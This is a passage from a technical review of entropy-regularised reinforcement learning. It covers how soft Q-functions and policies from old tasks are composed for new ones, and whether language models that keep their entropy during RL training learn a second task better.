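Todorov avoids the third condition by letting the agent choose the probabilities of the next state directly. The control cost is the KL divergence between those probabilities and those of the uncontrolled system. For example, if an agent can bias a fair coin and heads has a cost of 1, the optimal bias makes heads come up 27 per cent of the time. In the continuous-time version, the agent can only push the system, as a motor does. Todorov used this version to model a two-jointed arm with about 20 million discrete states. A mixture of the controllers for two targets moved the hand to one or the other, depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand.

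van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, proved that the rule also holds for the kind of problem that soft Q-learning solves, under the conditions above. They then let the temperature go to zero, where the combined Q-value of each action becomes the larger of the two old Q-values. This is exact for standard reward maximisation, so an agent needs no entropy to solve "A or B". What the soft version adds is control over the mixture, because giving one task a larger weight in the sum makes the agent favour its goal. At zero temperature the weights have no effect.

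They tested the zero-temperature rule in a grid game with six objects, in which the agent sees only an image of the screen. One network learned to collect purple objects and another blue ones. By taking the larger Q-value for each action, the agent went to the nearest purple or blue object with no further training. Training one soft policy directly on the combined task was harder, because the policy was extremely random at a high temperature and lost some of its alternatives at a low one. In this game, combining two separate Q-functions preserved the options more reliably than relying on the entropy of a single policy.

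*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends exact composition to every logical operator, including "and", again without entropy regularization. The method still requires the tasks to differ only in their final rewards.

### Doing two things at once

Robots often have to meet several requirements at once, such as reaching a block while avoiding an obstacle. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) treats the combined reward as the average of the separate rewards, and approximates its soft Q-function by averaging the soft Q-functions learned for the separate tasks.

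Suppose three actions have Q-values of (2, 1.5, 0) in one task and (0, 1.5, 2) in the other. The averages are (1, 1.5, 1), so the middle action is best, though neither greedy policy would take it. Averaging soft Q-values gives a policy proportional to the square root of the product of the two soft policies, so an action is likely only if both old policies give it a reasonable probability.

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition* (Liu and Ahmad, 2023) uses this product directly. The product of two Gaussian policies is another Gaussian, so a robot can calculate it at every step without training a new network. Their agent matched SAC on single tasks and transferred to new ones in two simulated environments. But the product can work badly when the old policies disagree. In the earlier steering example, multiplying two policies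 with equal spread, one centred on −0.8 and the other on +0.8, gives a policy centred on 0, which hits the obstacle.

Standard Q-values would work just as well in the example with three actions. If the episode ends after one choice, each Q-value is a reward, and averaging them gives the right answer at any temperature. But the agent needs the old Q-functions, because a deterministic policy doesn't show that the middle action was almost as good as the best.

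Averaging old Q-functions becomes unreliable when a choice has later consequences. Suppose an agent picks one of two doors, each leading to two levers. Behind door X, one lever gives a reward of 1 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, and the other does the reverse. Behind door Y, both levers give 0.75 in both tasks. If the new task's reward is the average of the two, X is worth 0.5 and Y is worth 0.75. But each old Q-function gives X a value of 1, because an agent doing only that task would pull the rewarded lever, so their average favors X.

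| Values the agent uses | Door X | Door Y | Probability of choosing Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standard Q-values | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average of soft Q-values, α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Correct soft Q-values, α = 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The size of the error follows from the soft policy's formula. Let Q̄ and V̄ be the averages of the two tasks' Q-values and values in the next state. Since π = exp((Q − V)/α), the square root of π₁π₂ is exp((Q̄ − V̄)/α). Adding this up over the actions and taking logarithms gives

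V̄ − α log Σ exp(Q̄/α) = −α log Σ √(π₁π₂)

The left side is how much averaging overrates that state, assuming nothing happens after the next choice. The right side is zero if the two old policies are identical and grows as they diverge. Behind door Y both policies choose evenly between the levers, so the error is zero. Behind door X they almost never pull the same lever, and the error is 0.43.

Haarnoja and colleagues prove a bound for longer tasks. The averaged Q-function is never too low, and at α = 1 it is too high by at most C, where

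C(s, a) = γ E[D(π₁, π₂) + max C(s′, a′)]

D is the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the old policies, or −2 log Σ √(π₁π₂). The bound adds up D along the path where the policies disagree most. Haarnoja and colleagues think the bound is probably quite loose. For door X, with D multiplied by the temperature, it is 0.86, twice the actual error.

They also argue that deterministic policies are poorly suited to composition, because the divergence between two different deterministic policies is infinite. This overstates the difference, because for other temperatures the bound multiplies the divergence by α, and the error stays finite as α goes to zero. For door X, the error rises only from 0.43 at α = 0.1 to 0.5 at zero. Raising the temperature shrinks the error, and above α = 0.41 the soft average ranks Y first. But the policy is then so random that it never picks Y more than 54 per cent of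 the time, whatever the temperature.

### Pushing a cylinder and stacking blocks

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested averaging on a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder. Some old tasks required a particular left–right position and another a particular front–back position, so a soft policy for one task could leave the cylinder anywhere along a line. The combined task was to push the cylinder to the point where two of these lines cross. The table shows the cylinder's average distance from that point.

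| Target | Soft Q-learning, trained directly | Soft Q-learning, averaged | DDPG, trained directly | DDPG, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Averaging the Q-functions did at least as well as direct training for both algorithms, and needed no new data. Choosing actions from the averaged Q-function required training a new network, but that took very little time. Soft Q-learning had no clear advantage over DDPG, which uses no entropy, because the differences were small compared with the variation in the results, so standard Q-values were good enough for this task.

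They then trained one policy to stack Lego blocks with a real robot arm and another to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, they ran each policy and the combination of the two ten times. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked them in three runs. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten. They had also rewarded the avoidance policy for moving towards the target block, so the two policies' movements already had much in common. They didn't combine DDPG policies on the real robot, so the experiment shows that composition works there but not that it requires maximum-entropy training.

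### When the old tasks conflict

Averaging is optimistic because it values each action as if the agent could complete both tasks fully. A more cautious method, generalised policy improvement, calculates each action's value on the new task under every old policy and uses the highest. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt et al., 2019) extended this method to MaxEnt policies and proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every old one. To value an old policy on a new mix of rewards, the agent must have recorded the rewards for all the old tasks during training.

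This method chooses door Y in the example because either old policy would earn 0.75 once it was through that door. But if the levers behind Y were several moves away, both old policies would turn back towards X after one step towards Y, so the agent would not head for Y based on their values.

Hunt and colleagues showed both kinds of failure in an 8 × 8 grid, giving the two old tasks equal weight in each test.

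| Old tasks | Averaging | Best old policy | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left; go right | Fails to commit to a direction | Good | Good |
| Go left; go up | Good | Often misses one of the rewards | Good |
| Separate rewards of 1 in one corner, shared rewards of 0.75 in another | Poor | Poor | Good |

Their correction subtracts the over-optimism from the average. For equal weights, it is

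C(s, a) = −αγ E[log Σ √(π₁π₂) exp(−C(s′, a′)/α)]

The correction C extends the error formula for the doors to any number of steps. Hunt and colleagues prove that subtracting C from the averaged Q-function gives the optimal soft Q-function for the combined task. Unlike the bound, this correction is exact, and it holds with discounting and random outcomes. The agent can learn C from stored experience of the old tasks, without knowing what reward an action in one task would have earned in the other.

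Hunt and colleagues also tested the method on a moving point, a five-jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant", with the same arrangement of separate and shared rewards. Averaging did badly on all four. On the point and arm tasks, the corrected policy found the shared reward, while choosing the best old policy mostly led to one of the separate rewards. On the ant, both methods almost always reached the shared reward, so choosing the best old policy doesn't always miss it. They also trained a single network to predict Q-values for any mix of the two rewards. This approach is also optimal in principle, but it failed to learn a good policy for the ant.

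The agent has to learn the correction for every mix of the old rewards, which gets harder as the number of tasks grows. Hunt and colleagues tried learning it only for the equal mix and scaling it for the others. This worked almost as well, except on the moving point, where they also had to use the cautious method's values as a lower limit.

The experiments compared only MaxEnt policies, so they don't test whether entropy was necessary. The mathematics suggests it wasn't. As α goes to zero, the expected term in the correction becomes the average of the two old values minus the best corrected Q-value in the next state. A standard agent that had kept both Q-functions could also learn this correction.

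### Starting from the old solution

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) shows how to reuse a soft solution after any change in reward, even if the new task is not a mixture of old ones.

1. The soft Bellman equation gives r = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], and the soft policy's formula gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π_old(a|s).
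2. The old reward is therefore r = α log π_old(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].
3. Let κ be the change in reward. On the new task the agent maximises the discounted sum of r + κ − α log π(a|s).
4. After substituting step 2, each −γV(s′) cancels the V in the following step. Only the value of the starting state remains, and no policy can change that. The agent therefore maximises the discounted sum of κ − α log(π(a|s)/π_old(a|s)).

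The average of the last logarithm is the KL divergence from the old policy. Learning the new task is therefore equivalent to maximising the change in reward minus a penalty for departing from the old policy. The old policy replaces the uniform policy, which is the reference in the usual MaxEnt objective. The new soft Q-function is the old one plus a correction K, which is the optimal soft Q-function of this altered problem. Adamczyk and colleagues prove similar results for changed dynamics and for any function of several old rewards, which generalises the correction by Hunt and colleagues.

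The result also limits how much the soft values can change. An agent that follows the old policy incurs no penalty, so if no reward changes by more than 0.1 and γ = 0.9, no soft value changes by more than 1. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) uses the same idea to bound a new task's value function using solutions to old tasks.

The cancellation in step 4 also allows reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards that speed up learning without changing the best policy. If the agent receives an extra γV(s′) − V(s) at each step, where V is the old soft value, these extra rewards have the same total for every policy. But the agent gets an immediate signal when it moves to a state that was valuable in the old task. Adamczyk and colleagues tested this in mazes where the goal moved from one bottom corner to the other. Shaping made the calculation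 converge in fewer rounds, with a greater reduction in larger mazes. They also moved the wall between the corners to vary how much the two solutions had in common, but this barely affected the speed of convergence, which is surprising if the speedup comes from the shared part of the route.

In a separate test, two maze tasks were combined with "or", using the larger of the old Q-values as the initial guess. This guess was already close to optimal, and learning K took far fewer rounds than learning the new Q-function from scratch.

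All these tests used exact calculations on small mazes with known rules, so the agent never had to explore. An old soft solution changes how the agent represents the new task but doesn't indicate where the new reward is, and it can mislead exploration. In the column of cells, if the reward moves from the bottom to the top, the formula for K gives the right solution. But an agent that starts with K = 0 follows the old soft policy, which almost never reaches the top at a low temperature.

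### An old policy as the reference

The reference policy can also come from several tasks. *Distral* (2017) trains one policy per task and distils them into a shared policy, which learns to imitate them all. A KL penalty keeps each task's policy close to the shared one. In a grid with two rooms joined by a corridor, the agents learned significantly faster than agents that learned each task separately with soft Q-learning. The shared policy had learned to keep moving in the same direction along the corridor, which a uniform reference would not encourage. The separate agents shared nothing, so the comparison doesn't show that the KL penalty is the best way to share learning between tasks.

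Step 4 has another practical consequence, which is that the agent needs only the old policy and not the old reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, use this to add a requirement to a trained robot when the original reward is unknown. They apply PPO to the reward

r_new + ω log π_old(a|s) − α log π(a|s)

If ω = α, this objective is the new reward with a KL penalty, which developers also use when fine-tuning language models. If the old policy is also optimal for the MaxEnt objective at the same α, the result is the best soft policy for the sum of the old and new rewards. Wang and colleagues also tuned ω and α separately because they expected real policies to violate these assumptions.

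The extra reward was a penalty on one joint's angle in HalfCheetah, and a bonus for height in Hopper and for sideways speed in Ant. The table shows the average total of the old and new rewards, using the best versions from five training runs.

| Robot | Old policy, unchanged | New reward only | KL penalty | Separate weights | Trained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,357 | −1,314 | 5,419 | 5,488 | 5,556 |
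| Hopper | 5,134 | 3,715 | 3,864 | 4,401 | 5,143 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 4,341 | 4,019 | 5,568 | 6,185 |

The method with separate weights beat the KL penalty on all three robots, but on HalfCheetah it was only slightly better than the old policy. On Hopper, every fine-tuned policy did worse than the old one. On Ant, the method with separate weights scored 1,341 on the original reward, compared with 4,581 for the old policy and 3,543 for training on both rewards.

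A likely cause is the form of the old policy. In theory, its probabilities reflect how much worse each alternative action would have been. But these policies were Gaussians with a single set of standard deviations for all states, so the penalty for a given change in action is the same whether the robot is about to fall or is standing safely. Wang and colleagues also suggest that policies would be easier to adapt if they could represent more complex distributions.

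A deterministic old policy would be even worse, because it gives every action but one zero probability, so the penalty for trying any other would be infinite. This is the strongest reason to keep entropy in a policy that someone else will reuse, but it applies only if the old Q-function is unavailable, since the Q-function holds the same information more directly.

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need separate old tasks. The agent trains once on a fixed set of experience, and afterwards a user can describe a new reward as a vector and get a policy for it with no further training. Shrinking the vector gives entropy more weight relative to reward, so the user can choose how random the policy should be for each new reward instead of carrying over a fixed amount of randomness from training.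 In a simple test with training data from uniformly random actions, the policies reached the goal at every entropy weight tested and became more deterministic as the weight fell.

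## Whether language models that keep their entropy learn a second task better

Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning on one task and then another, such as competition mathematics and then operating apps. If retained entropy helps an agent adapt, it should make the second round of training easier.

### A policy over tokens

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for the next token are its policy. In the tasks below, a program checks the finished answer and usually gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers normally report the average entropy per token in nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms.

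A common algorithm for this training is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO. It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then uses the advantage to raise or lower the probability of every token in that answer. GRPO typically updates the model several times on the same answers. RLOO, a simpler method, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and updates only once before sampling new answers. Neither algorithm trains a value function.

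If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. Suppose a new task needs an approach that the model uses in 10 per cent of its answers. Then 57 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one success. If earlier training has cut the approach's share to 0.1 per cent, only 0.8 per cent of groups do. This is the main reason to expect a model that has lost its entropy to struggle with a second task.

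### Why reinforcement lowers entropy

In a state with two possible tokens, a policy with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Reinforcing the likely token might move the policy to (0.95, 0.05), which lowers the entropy to 0.20. Reinforcing the unlikely token might move it to (0.8, 0.2), which raises the entropy to 0.50. But if training keeps reinforcing the unlikely token, that token eventually becomes the likely one and the entropy falls again.

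In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues at Apple derive a general formula for the change in entropy. In the steps below, A is a token's advantage, and L is its log-probability minus the policy's average log-probability, so L is positive for likely tokens.

1. An update with learning rate η moves the model's parameters in the direction g, the average of A·u over tokens, where u is the gradient of a token's log-probability.
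2. Entropy rises fastest in the direction h, the average of −L·u.
3. For a small update, the entropy therefore changes by about η times the dot product of g and h.
4. If the gradients of different tokens are unrelated, this simplifies to a change proportional to −E[π A L].

Entropy falls when likely tokens have the higher advantages and rises when unlikely tokens do. If the likely token in the example earns 1 and the other earns 0, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, and the entropy falls by about 0.036η. If the rewards are swapped, it rises by the same amount.

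Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar formula in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* and checked it while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The fall in entropy closely followed the covariance that the formula predicts. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy prompts, where the model's preferred answers were more often right. A model that already tends to prefer correct answers therefore loses entropy just by learning from its rewards.

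*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that collapse is also easier to trigger than to reverse, because the model samples likely tokens more often. In the two-token example, this doesn't hold on average. The model samples the likely token nine times as often, but reinforcing the unlikely one by the same amount changes entropy nine times as much, so the two effects cancel unless the rewards differ. The argument is stronger for small samples, since a group of eight answers misses the unlikely token 43 per cent of the time.

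### Reward and remaining entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. On average, 73 per cent of the loss in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. They found that one formula fitted the runs well:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on test problems, H is the remaining entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy reaches zero. With illustrative values of a = 0.5 and b = 1.1, accuracy rises from 0.28 to 0.55 as entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but only by another 0.05 as entropy falls from 0.1 to zero.

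After fitting the constants on the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about 1 percentage point. The constants were the same for GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm. But the fit doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to become more accurate. Any training that makes a model both more accurate and more confident, quickly at first and then slowly, would produce a similar curve. Cui and colleagues say the relationship may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other models or training data.

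Cui and colleagues also tested methods that limit the loss of entropy, and these showed that accuracy didn't depend on using up the entropy. One of them, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, at most 0.2 per cent of the total. It kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO's final level, and average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for the 7B model and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for the 32B model. However, they found no relation between the amount of entropy their methods kept and the final score.

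### When rounding causes the collapse

Some collapses come partly from rounding errors. GRPO and related methods keep PPO's limit on each update, which depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Common training software rounds the logarithms of both probabilities to a 16-bit format called BF16 before calculating the ratio. For a token with a probability between about 0.0003 and 0.018, the rounding can change the ratio by up to 3 per cent.

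Petrenko and colleagues prove that the rounded ratio is too high on average. Tokens that training is making more likely therefore reach the upper limit too early, and tokens it is making less likely reach the lower limit too late. Both errors reduce entropy. The effect on training was large, even though the average bias is less than 0.01 per cent for the tokens above and rounding changed the outcome of the limit for fewer than one token in 1,000.

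Entropy collapsed when researchers trained Qwen-3-8B with DAPO, a method whose limits of 0.8 and 1.28 let probabilities rise further than they fall and so tend to preserve entropy. After they removed the rounding and switched training to FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly. FP16 also reduces differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model, so the rounding bias is probably not the whole explanation. Still, some collapses that researchers attributed to an algorithm may have been caused by numerical errors.

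The starting model also affects how much entropy is lost. In the Apple experiments with Qwen 3, GRPO usually lost more entropy than RLOO, but with the older Qwen 2.5 32B, RLOO's entropy collapsed quickly and GRPO's did not. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists other proposed causes of entropy loss, including network architecture, and proposes another, a gradual build-up of variance that degrades the distribution the model is learning.

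### Controlling entropy during training

The traditional way to maintain entropy is to add an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient. Cui and colleagues found this method sensitive to the coefficient. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model did no better than the other versions.

Petrenko and colleagues instead adjust the control during training. Their REPO methods subtract a multiple of L from each token's advantage, which favours unlikely tokens. REPO-R, the version they tested most, makes the adjustment proportional to the size of the advantage and uses the plain log-probability in place of L:

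- for a positive advantage, A becomes A(1 − ζ log π)
- for a negative advantage, A becomes A(1 + ζ log π)

At ζ = 0.05, the advantage of a token with a probability of 0.01 increases by 0.23, so 1 becomes 1.23 and −1 becomes −0.77. The advantage of a token with a probability of 0.9 barely changes. The algorithm records the model's entropy at the start and tries to hold it there. It doubles ζ when entropy is too low, halves it when entropy is too high, and can make ζ negative to push entropy down.

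ADAPO, their other method, applies the same idea to DAPO's limits. It moves the upper limit in small steps between 1.2 and 1.32, letting probabilities rise further when entropy falls below its starting level.

Other researchers also vary entropy control during training. Zhang, Fu and colleagues found that training only on updates that raise entropy preserved randomness but weakened learning, while training only on updates that lower it improved rewards early but reduced later exploration. Their method, PAPO, uses both kinds of update and changes their weights according to how fast entropy is falling. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, waits until entropy has fallen for some time and reward has stopped improving. It then returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and continues with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a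 search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps in its first version and exploded in a later one.

### The second-task experiment

Petrenko and colleagues tested sequential learning by training Qwen-3-8B with GRPO, DAPO or REPO-R on 563 competition mathematics problems. They then continued training each method's best checkpoint on AppWorld, where a model completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. They also ran the experiment in the reverse order, and used three random seeds throughout.

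In both orders, the model trained with GRPO did worst on the second task. The models trained with DAPO and REPO-R started the second round with more entropy and kept exploring. Petrenko and colleagues describe the GRPO model as significantly worse, but they show the results in learning curves, without a table of scores.

Training on mathematics first is the fairer test, because the three methods did about equally well on mathematics in the separate single-task runs. Their average scores on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest, were 0.45 for GRPO, 0.43 for DAPO and 0.45 for REPO-R. GRPO had reduced the model's entropy by 47 per cent, while DAPO had raised it by 158 per cent and REPO-R by 91 per cent, so none of the three models kept its original entropy.

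The main weakness is that Petrenko and colleagues don't state which algorithm they used in the second round. If each model continued with its own method, as their description suggests, GRPO may have done poorly because the model lost useful alternatives during the first task or because GRPO explored too little during the second. GRPO also did worse on AppWorld without earlier mathematics training, averaging 0.46 on the normal test, compared with 0.49 for REPO-R and 0.51 for DAPO. At least part of the gap could therefore appear even if the models had started the second task from the same policy.

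### A replication and its missing arms

Becker, Philips and Garg (2026), in *Continued Training with Entropy Preserving RL*, tested the idea again at Applied Compute, a company that trains custom models. They trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, first on tau2-bench, where it handles airline and retail customer service, and then on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

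With GRPO, entropy fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 during the first task, but REPO-R held it at around 0.26. Both models reached similar scores on customer service, so keeping entropy did not visibly hurt performance. On IFBench, the GRPO model improved at first and then declined to about 0.61, while the REPO-R model kept improving.

Becker and colleagues do specify the second algorithm: each model continued with the method it had used before. The design therefore has two gaps:

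| | GRPO on the second task | REPO-R on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the first task | Improved, then declined | Not run |
| REPO-R on the first task | Not run | Kept improving |

Switching a model trained first with GRPO to REPO-R would test whether restoring entropy is enough. If the model still lagged behind, the likely cause would be something it lost in the first round. The collapsed model improved at first, which suggests that it could still learn, and its later decline may have come from using GRPO for longer.

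Becker and colleagues ran one controlled comparison. Starting from the same REPO-R checkpoint, they trained a second copy on IFBench with the entropy target raised from about 0.27 to 0.32. That copy scored higher than the ordinary REPO-R model at every test from step 189 onwards, 89 steps into the second task, and kept its customer-service skills. The two copies started with identical policies, so the improvement must have come from the second round of training. Similarly, Grieco and colleagues' robot arm recovered best when they reset its policy's spread. But Becker and colleagues show one learning curve per method and mention no repeated runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

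Entropy can also recover by itself when the task changes. The GRPO model's entropy rose briefly at the start of IFBench training before collapsing again. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model's entropy over the text of a prompt falls faster for prompts similar to its training tasks than for other prompts. A model with low entropy on its first task may therefore have higher entropy on the second, so researchers should measure entropy on the second task before training on it.

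Evidence from models that start reinforcement learning with different amounts of entropy is mixed. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models that first imitated worked solutions for different lengths of time. The model that imitated longest began GRPO with the least entropy and lost 78 per cent of it, compared with 37 per cent for the model that imitated for the shortest time. But in one set of runs, a checkpoint with more entropy than two others (0.192, against 0.163 and 0.137) did worse than both after reinforcement learning. Longer imitation also changes other things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of entropy.

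### When less entropy gives better answers

On a single task, making a model more certain can improve its answers even without information about which answers are right. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) trained models to be more confident on a single example without its correct answer, and matched or beat reinforcement learning methods that used far more data. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used the model's confidence as the only reward, and accuracy rose on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Some of the largest gains came from models that started with accuracy near zero because they didn't follow the instructions, so those gains may partly come from following instructions better.

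Sharpening helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right. If a model gives the correct answer 60 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, always giving the more likely answer raises its accuracy to 100 per cent. If the percentages are reversed, its accuracy falls to zero. *Semantic Voting* (2025) reports that minimising entropy works inconsistently across models and tasks, and can fail when a task doesn't match the tendencies a model learned in pretraining. A new task is more likely to cause this problem than a familiar one.

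Petrenko and colleagues' single-task results also don't show that more entropy is better. The table gives average scores for the larger Qwen-3-32B, with the change in entropy in brackets.

| Method | AppWorld, harder test | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.61 (−36%) | 0.53 (+28%) |
| GRPO | 0.46 (−57%) | 0.51 (+40%) |
| REPO-R | 0.54 (+7%) | 0.49 (+117%) |
| ADAPO | 0.58 (+102%) | 0.46 (+198%) |
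| DAPO | 0.52 (+298%) | 0.43 (+519%) |

On AppWorld, RLOO had the best average on the harder test despite losing about a third of its entropy. ADAPO was slightly ahead on the normal test, at 0.78 against 0.77. On the AIME, the lower a method's entropy, the higher it scored. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that Qwen 3 had already learned this kind of mathematics thoroughly, whereas AppWorld requires more exploration.

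They argue that a model's cumulative entropy over training matters more than its final entropy, because test accuracy rose with cumulative entropy. But cumulative entropy can only increase during training, and accuracy usually increases too. Later checkpoints would therefore tend to have both higher cumulative entropy and higher accuracy, even if entropy had no effect.

The most direct challenge to keeping entropy before a change of task comes from Zhang and Selvendran (2026), in *Sharpen Before You Adapt*. They took five versions of Qwen3-4B and gave each 15 training steps on mathematics problems without answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. These are averages over two seeds:

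| Starting version | Entropy at the start | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, trained on questions it was unsure about | 3.39 | 0.717 | 0.713 | −0.004 |
| Original model | 1.19 | 0.672 | 0.771 | +0.099 |
| SPIRAL, briefly trained on one game | 0.34 | 0.747 | 0.771 | +0.024 |
| Trained on its own majority answers | 0.18 | 0.710 | 0.767 | +0.057 |
| SPIRAL, fully trained on several games | 0.07 | 0.755 | 0.787 | +0.032 |

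The version with the least entropy finished with the highest accuracy, although its earlier training had been on games. But it also started with the highest accuracy, and the original model, which had the second-highest entropy, improved most. Zhang and Selvendran focus instead on the final accuracy divided by an estimate of the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right. By that measure, models that started with lower entropy generally did better. However, the measure mainly reflects how reliably a model gives answers it can already find, not how quickly it learns.

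Zhang and Selvendran made only one deliberate intervention, which was to train the original model on its own majority answers. This cut the entropy from 1.19 to 0.18 but barely changed final accuracy, which was 0.767 instead of 0.771. The setting also favours sharp policies, because a model whose answers vary widely gives unreliable majority votes. That drawback wouldn't apply to a second task where a program checks the answers. They limit their claim to short adaptation without such feedback and say a controlled test is still necessary.

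### A local bonus without a soft value function

Most of these methods are only loosely related to MaxEnt reinforcement learning. Petrenko and colleagues prove that REPO-D, a close relative of REPO-R, is equivalent to an entropy bonus on the current token. REPO-D needs only the probability of the token the model chose, but computing the bonus exactly requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. DAPO and ADAPO have no entropy term and only change the limits on each update.

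None of them counts future entropy, so their results provide little evidence about whether a soft value function would help a language model learn a second task.

Adding future entropy in the usual way would reward a language model for long answers. If its answers have 0.3 nats of entropy per token, then with a temperature of α = 0.01 and no discounting, every 1,000 tokens would add 3 to the soft value, while a correct answer adds only 1. The model would gain more from rambling for 1,000 tokens than from being right, just as the walking robot in the experiments by Yu and colleagues collected entropy by doing the splits. A temperature ten times lower would reduce the bonus to 0.3 per 1,000 tokens, which could still favour long answers over equally correct short ones.

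Using the original model as the reference policy would avoid most of this problem, because adding random tokens would no longer increase the reward. The best policy would make correct answers more likely while keeping their relative probabilities the same as in the original model, so it would retain several ways of solving a problem. Cui and colleagues tried a similar KL penalty, but added it to the training loss instead of the reward. It kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy on the training task, and they didn't test the resulting models on a second task.
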